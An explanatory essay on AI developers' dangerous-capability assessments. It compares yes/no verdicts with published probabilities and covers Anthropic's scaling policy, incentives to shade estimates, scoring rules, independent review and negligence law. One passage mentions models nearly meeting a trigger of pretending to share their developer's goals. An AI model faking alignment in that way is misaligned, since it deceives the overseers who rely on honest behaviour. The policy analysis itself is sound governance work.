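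A fixed goal also helps inside the company. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits Anthropic's policy with making its models harder to jailbreak for help with chemical and biological weapons. Engineers had to build classifiers into the production systems, other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers blocked, and partners hosting the models had to run the same protections. Busy people cooperated because the company had publicly set the goal. Karnofsky worked on the policy, so he isn't a neutral judge, though he says he is unsure whether the result justified the effort.

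A fixed promise can also be useful to outsiders. GovAI argues that Anthropic's old pledge to pause made releasing a model without adequate safeguards a greater risk to the company's reputation, and that an actual pause would have been a credible signal of danger. It doubts that people would react as strongly to a report in which the company called the risk unacceptably high but justified the release anyway.

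Governments could also agree in advance on how to respond to a particular capability. Transformer describes a proposal to choose policy responses to possible events, such as a model gaining a specific capability, before they happen. *There Is a Solution to AI's Existential Risk Problem* proposes a treaty based on red-line capabilities, with the most powerful nations checking each other's compliance. If one government's experts said 15% and another's said 40%, each government could wait for the other to change its estimate. If both agreed that a model had reached a red line, both would know to act. But that agreement would be hard to get, since Anthropic couldn't make a strong case to others while it was unsure of its own verdict.

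### Bargaining over a verdict

Companies can bargain over verdicts too. Under Anthropic's old policy, declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds for weapons or AI research would have forced the company to pause or slow down, whatever its competitors did. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked these capabilities, or that safeguards were on track, though he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable calls. His account helps justify the policy change he led, but GovAI also thinks the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that it had reached a threshold.

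Pressure to reach a particular verdict can influence how a company defines "significantly help", how much evidence it considers enough, and whether it asks staff to reconsider their survey answers. The company can make each of these decisions in good faith and still reach the verdict it wanted.

A developer can also change its pledge. thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic employee, telling a critic of the original policy that its conditions for pausing were "very clear". Anthropic dropped the pledge in February 2026. In the LessWrong comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Hubinger says he had claimed only that the conditions were clear, not that they would never change. A critic replies that a company hasn't committed to anything if it can change the commitment at any time.

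Karnofsky rejects the idea that Anthropic can revise its policy at will, since he had been pushing for this revision for a year. Under Anthropic's rules, its board must approve changes in consultation with its Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the company publishes a list of the changes. These steps slow the company down, but they don't give any outsider a veto.

The clear promise still had the advantage that everyone could see what had changed when Anthropic withdrew it. thezvi reports that nearly all mainstream coverage described the company as abandoning or walking back its core safety promises. An estimate that drifted from 12% to 8% over the same period probably would not have produced similar headlines.

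*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* describes triggers that people might have written in 2020, such as a model pretending to share its developer's goals. It argues that models have since met or nearly met all of them, and that companies should pause as if they had promised to. This suggests that people can change their minds about what should stop development as models approach it, though it isn't evidence of broken commitments, because no company made these promises.

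### A trigger at 10%

A developer could instead promise to add full safeguards whenever it estimates at least a 10% probability that a model has the dangerous capability. This is also a bright line, and in one way it is easier to apply than a capability threshold, because a developer always knows its own estimate but may never find out whether the model has the capability.

The Carnegie Endowment essay supporting if-then commitments concedes that it will probably never be possible to rule out a dangerous capability completely, so a developer that makes such a commitment has to tolerate some doubt. A note in the essay gives "greater than 10 percent" as an example of the "substantial chance" in its threshold. That figure is the attacker's chance of success, not the probability that the model has the capability, but it shows that a fixed commitment can include a number. Barnett and Thiergart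 propose that regulators halt development when tests reveal a "sufficiently high probability" of danger, and they treat red lines as one way to apply this rule.

The obvious objection is that assessors would instead face pressure to lower their estimate. Suppose a model fails the hard test from earlier, which 80% of capable models and 10% of incapable ones pass. If the assessors' prior was 38%, the probability falls to 12% and the developer has to add the safeguards. If their prior was 31%, it falls to 9% and the developer doesn't have to. An outsider would struggle to prove that the assessors really believed 38%.

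A developer that only gives verdicts could shade its prior in the same way and report "not reached" without publishing a number for anyone to question. But it takes a bigger risk, because its verdict is proved wrong if someone later shows that the model had the capability. A developer that said 9% can reply that one such model in eleven should turn out to be capable, and a single case won't show whether it is telling the truth.

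Publishing the prior before the test makes it harder for the developer to shade the final probability. Once it has committed to a prior of 38% and to the two pass rates, anyone can calculate that the probability falls to 12% if the model fails. The developer could still shade the prior, but it would have to do so before knowing how much shading it needed.

Another remedy is to make the consequences increase gradually with the estimate. In the earlier example, full safeguards cost 50, so moving an estimate from 12% to 9% saves the developer 50. If the developer instead had to spend 5 on safeguards for each percentage point, the same change would save only 15. This works for measures that come in degrees, such as the number of people monitoring users, but not for a decision to delay.

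Karnofsky's remedy was to reduce the consequences of an unwelcome conclusion. He expects honesty to be easier in Anthropic's new risk reports because such a conclusion no longer commits the company to a drastic response. That is plausible, but the conclusion then binds the company less. Replacing the verdict with a probability doesn't remove this trade-off, because a trigger with drastic consequences still puts pressure on whoever decides whether the model has met it.

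### Paying people to be honest

Forecasters have a partial answer to shading, called a proper scoring rule. It is a way of scoring predictions that gives people the best expected score when they report what they really believe. The Brier score from the last section is one. If an assessor believes the probability is p but reports r, the expected score is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)².

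A lower score is better. The assessor can't change the first term on the right, and the second is zero only if r equals p. An assessor who believes the probability is 20% expects a score of 0.160 if they report 20% and 0.172 if they report 9%.

But the penalty for a small lie is tiny. Reporting 9% when the developer believes 12% worsens its expected score by 0.03², or 0.0009. If the lower figure saves the developer 50 in safeguards, a fine would have to exceed 55,000 per Brier point to outweigh the savings. That is about 55 times the expected loss from releasing a capable model unguarded in the same example. A scoring rule is therefore a poor way to discipline the company as a whole. It could work better for individual assessors, if their pay depends on their scores and not on whether the model is released.

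Scoring stated probabilities also works only if the claims are eventually resolved, and true and false claims are resolved equally often. Take 100 models, each given an honest 20% probability of having a dangerous capability, and suppose 20 of them have it. Testers eventually confirm the capability in half of those 20, but can prove its absence in only one in ten of the other 80. That leaves 18 resolved claims, 10 true and 8 false. The honest 20% looks much too low, and an assessor who expected this pattern would get the best score by reporting 56%. If the developer stopped looking for the capability after a reassuring first test, low probabilities would score best.

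A panel that has to judge every claim on a fixed date would avoid this bias. But the assessors would be predicting the panel's decision, so the score would be only as good as the panel's judgement.

### Seventy resolved cases

Suppose a developer has stated 10% for many models, but 20% of them really have the capability. To accuse it of understating the risk, an outsider might want at most a 5% chance of accusing an honest developer and an 80% chance of catching this one. The usual approximation for the number of resolved cases is

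[(1.645 × √(0.10 × 0.90) + 0.84 × √(0.20 × 0.80)) / (0.20 − 0.10)]² ≈ 69.

The 1.645 comes from the 5% limit on false accusations, and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. If the developer made five determinations a year, all at 10% and all eventually resolved, it would need about 14 years to supply enough cases. By then it would have replaced its tests and probably most of its assessors.

The table of verdicts near the start of this reference has ten rows, covering two companies and several kinds of capability. Even if one company had ten resolved cases at a stated 10%, an outsider applying the 5% limit would need to see at least four crossings before accusing it of stating too low a probability. If the true rate were 20%, four or more crossings would occur only 12% of the time.

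Large lies are easier to catch than small ones. If half of the models given a 10% probability turn out to have the dangerous capability, eight resolved cases give an 86% chance of detecting the lie. But telling a true 12% from a stated 9% takes more than 600 cases, and a trigger at 10% encourages developers to make this kind of small understatement.

Pooling cases from several companies would help show whether the industry understates its risks, but an honest company's results could hide a dishonest one's. A few resolved cases are also too few to measure how often a "not reached" verdict is wrong, though people have less reason to attempt that measurement when they are given a verdict instead of a probability.

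Barnett and Thiergart point out that nobody has a track record of forecasting capabilities from these tests, and that there may be few generations of models before dangerous ones arrive. Waiting for seventy cases could make the warning come too late.

### Quicker checks

Developers can score assessors on questions that resolve sooner. If assessors predict 25 test results for each of four models, outsiders can score 100 predictions within a year. These provide less evidence than 100 independent questions would, because results on similar tests tend to be correlated. An assessor could also predict test scores honestly and distort only the estimate that triggers safeguards.

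Comparing the two kinds of prediction would expose some of this shading. For the hard test, a 9% probability that the model is capable implies that it should pass with probability

0.09 × 0.80 + 0.91 × 0.10 = 16%.

If the assessors privately predict a 40% chance that the model will pass the test, that implies a 43% probability that it is capable. To report a different probability consistently, they would have to shade their test prediction too, and the test result will be known within days. The developer must fix the test's pass rates beforehand for this check to work. Otherwise, the assessors can explain away a difference between the reported and implied probabilities.

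A second team could estimate the same probability from the same evidence, without seeing the developer's estimate. A rule could then require the developer to add safeguards if either estimate reached 10%. A developer that lowered its own estimate from 12% to 9% would still have to add them if the second team's estimate was 14%. This rule would cause more false alarms than relying on one estimate. If random error gave each team a one-in-five chance of putting a fairly safe model at 10% or higher, and the teams' errors were independent, at least one team would do so 36% of the time.

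The second team also has to be independent. Anthropic's rules for external reviewers exclude organisations with a financial interest in the company and warn against teams whose success depends entirely on working with it and similar companies. Karnofsky explains that such reviewers are hard to find because many Anthropic employees have social ties to the AI safety community and could become major donors to the non-profits best qualified to do the reviews. In its policy, Anthropic asks reviewers to comment within 30 days of receiving a report, so it could release a model before their estimate arrives, which would be too late to affect a trigger.

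Finally, outsiders could retest an older model with better prompts and tools. If they find the capability, that settles the claim. If they don't, they can still estimate the probability again. As with the browser test in the last section, well-calibrated estimates shouldn't rise or fall on average. Suppose a developer states 10% for each of five models, and a year later another team puts them at 3%, 4%, 25%, 30% and 38%. The average has doubled to 20%, which suggests that the original estimates were too low, although nobody knows whether any of the models has the capability.

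Five models are too few to be sure, and the second team may be wrong. The retest also has to match the original claim. If the claim covered only tools available by March 2027, success with a tool from 2028 doesn't show that the developer was mistaken.

### What a published 15% could mean in court

Company lawyers may worry that a published probability would become evidence against the company after an accident. A developer that wrote "15%" would struggle to argue that the danger was unforeseeable. How a court would use the number is uncertain, but American negligence law has a test that resembles the action threshold. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a defendant is at fault for omitting a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size.

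In the running example, safeguards cost 50 and avert 80% of a loss of 1,000. At 15%, they avert an expected loss of

0.15 × 0.80 × 1,000 = 120.

Given the published 15% probability, a developer that released the model without safeguards would look negligent. If it added them, the same 15% would help its defence. Delaying the release as well would have cost another 150 and averted only another 30 in harm, so releasing the model with safeguards was reasonable on these figures.

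Avoiding numbers is risky for the developer too. A verdict of "cannot rule out" also shows that the developer foresaw the danger, and it provides no figure to defend the decision. "Not reached" looks better, but only if nobody obtains internal messages in which the assessors discussed a 40% chance. It would be worse for safety if lawyers told assessors not to write down their estimates at all.

The main AI safety rules seem to let developers choose whether to state a probability that a model has a dangerous capability. Under the EU's voluntary code, developers may estimate risks in words or numbers but must still make a yes/no decision on whether the risks are acceptable. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion describes California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, as requiring developers to have safety frameworks and follow them. According to GovAI, SB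 53 also requires quarterly reports on catastrophic risk. None of these descriptions mentions a duty to state the probability that a model has a capability. The summaries of the two state laws are second-hand, though, and a company's duties depend on the exact wording of the statutes.

If a law requires a developer to follow its own framework, a numerical trigger could be easier to enforce than a yes/no verdict. Suppose the framework commits the developer to adding safeguards once it estimates at least a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous capability, and the developer's records show an estimate of 12% and no safeguards. A regulator could prove the breach from the framework and the records. To prove that a developer ignored a capability threshold, the regulator might first have to prove that the model had the capability.

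That would also give companies a reason to keep numbers out of the frameworks they use for legal compliance. GovAI notes that Anthropic has a separate document for its statutory obligations, so a probability in its voluntary policy wouldn't necessarily have legal force.

### A verdict for the obligation and a probability for the record

A developer can use both forms if it gives them different jobs. The verdict says whether the developer has to act, and the probability goes on record for others to use and check. An invented example might read:

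> Full safeguards are required. Our rule requires them if either our assessors or the outside team put the probability at 10% or more. Our assessors' median is 8%, and the outside team's is 14%. Both estimates concern the claim we published before testing, which a panel will judge on 1 March 2028.

This verdict is about what the developer must do, so it can be definite even though nobody is sure what the model can do. Anyone can check it against the two numbers and then check whether the safeguards are running. People who disagree about the model can still agree on the rule, which preserves much of what Karnofsky wanted from if-then commitments.

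Anthropic's current policy requires the company to publish a risk report every three to six months, discussing whether it believes its models have crossed each threshold and assessing the overall risk. The report also covers some earlier decisions and changes in safeguards. The policy doesn't require the report to include probabilities, but the company could add one for each threshold and explain any change to it in the next report.

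The combined form takes more work, and Karnofsky warns that heavy requirements can take safety staff away from more important tasks and encourage people to follow a rule's wording rather than its purpose. A small set of probabilities for models near a threshold would take much less work than a full elicitation for every model.

Combining a verdict with a probability also lets a developer mislead in new ways. It could advertise the verdict while everything goes well and point to the probability when something goes wrong. It could then excuse almost any outcome by saying, "We said 'not required', but we also said 8%." To prevent this, the developer has to specify in advance which statement triggers the safeguards, and accept that having honestly stated 8% doesn't excuse failing to follow the rule.

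Assessors who know that an estimate of 10% triggers an expensive response may also choose their number to fit the verdict. They could give their estimates to an outside auditor before anyone discusses the release, and the auditor could publish them a year later. That would weaken the pressure from colleagues and lawyers while keeping a record that can be scored for accuracy. But until then, governments and customers would have only the verdict when deciding what to do about the model.
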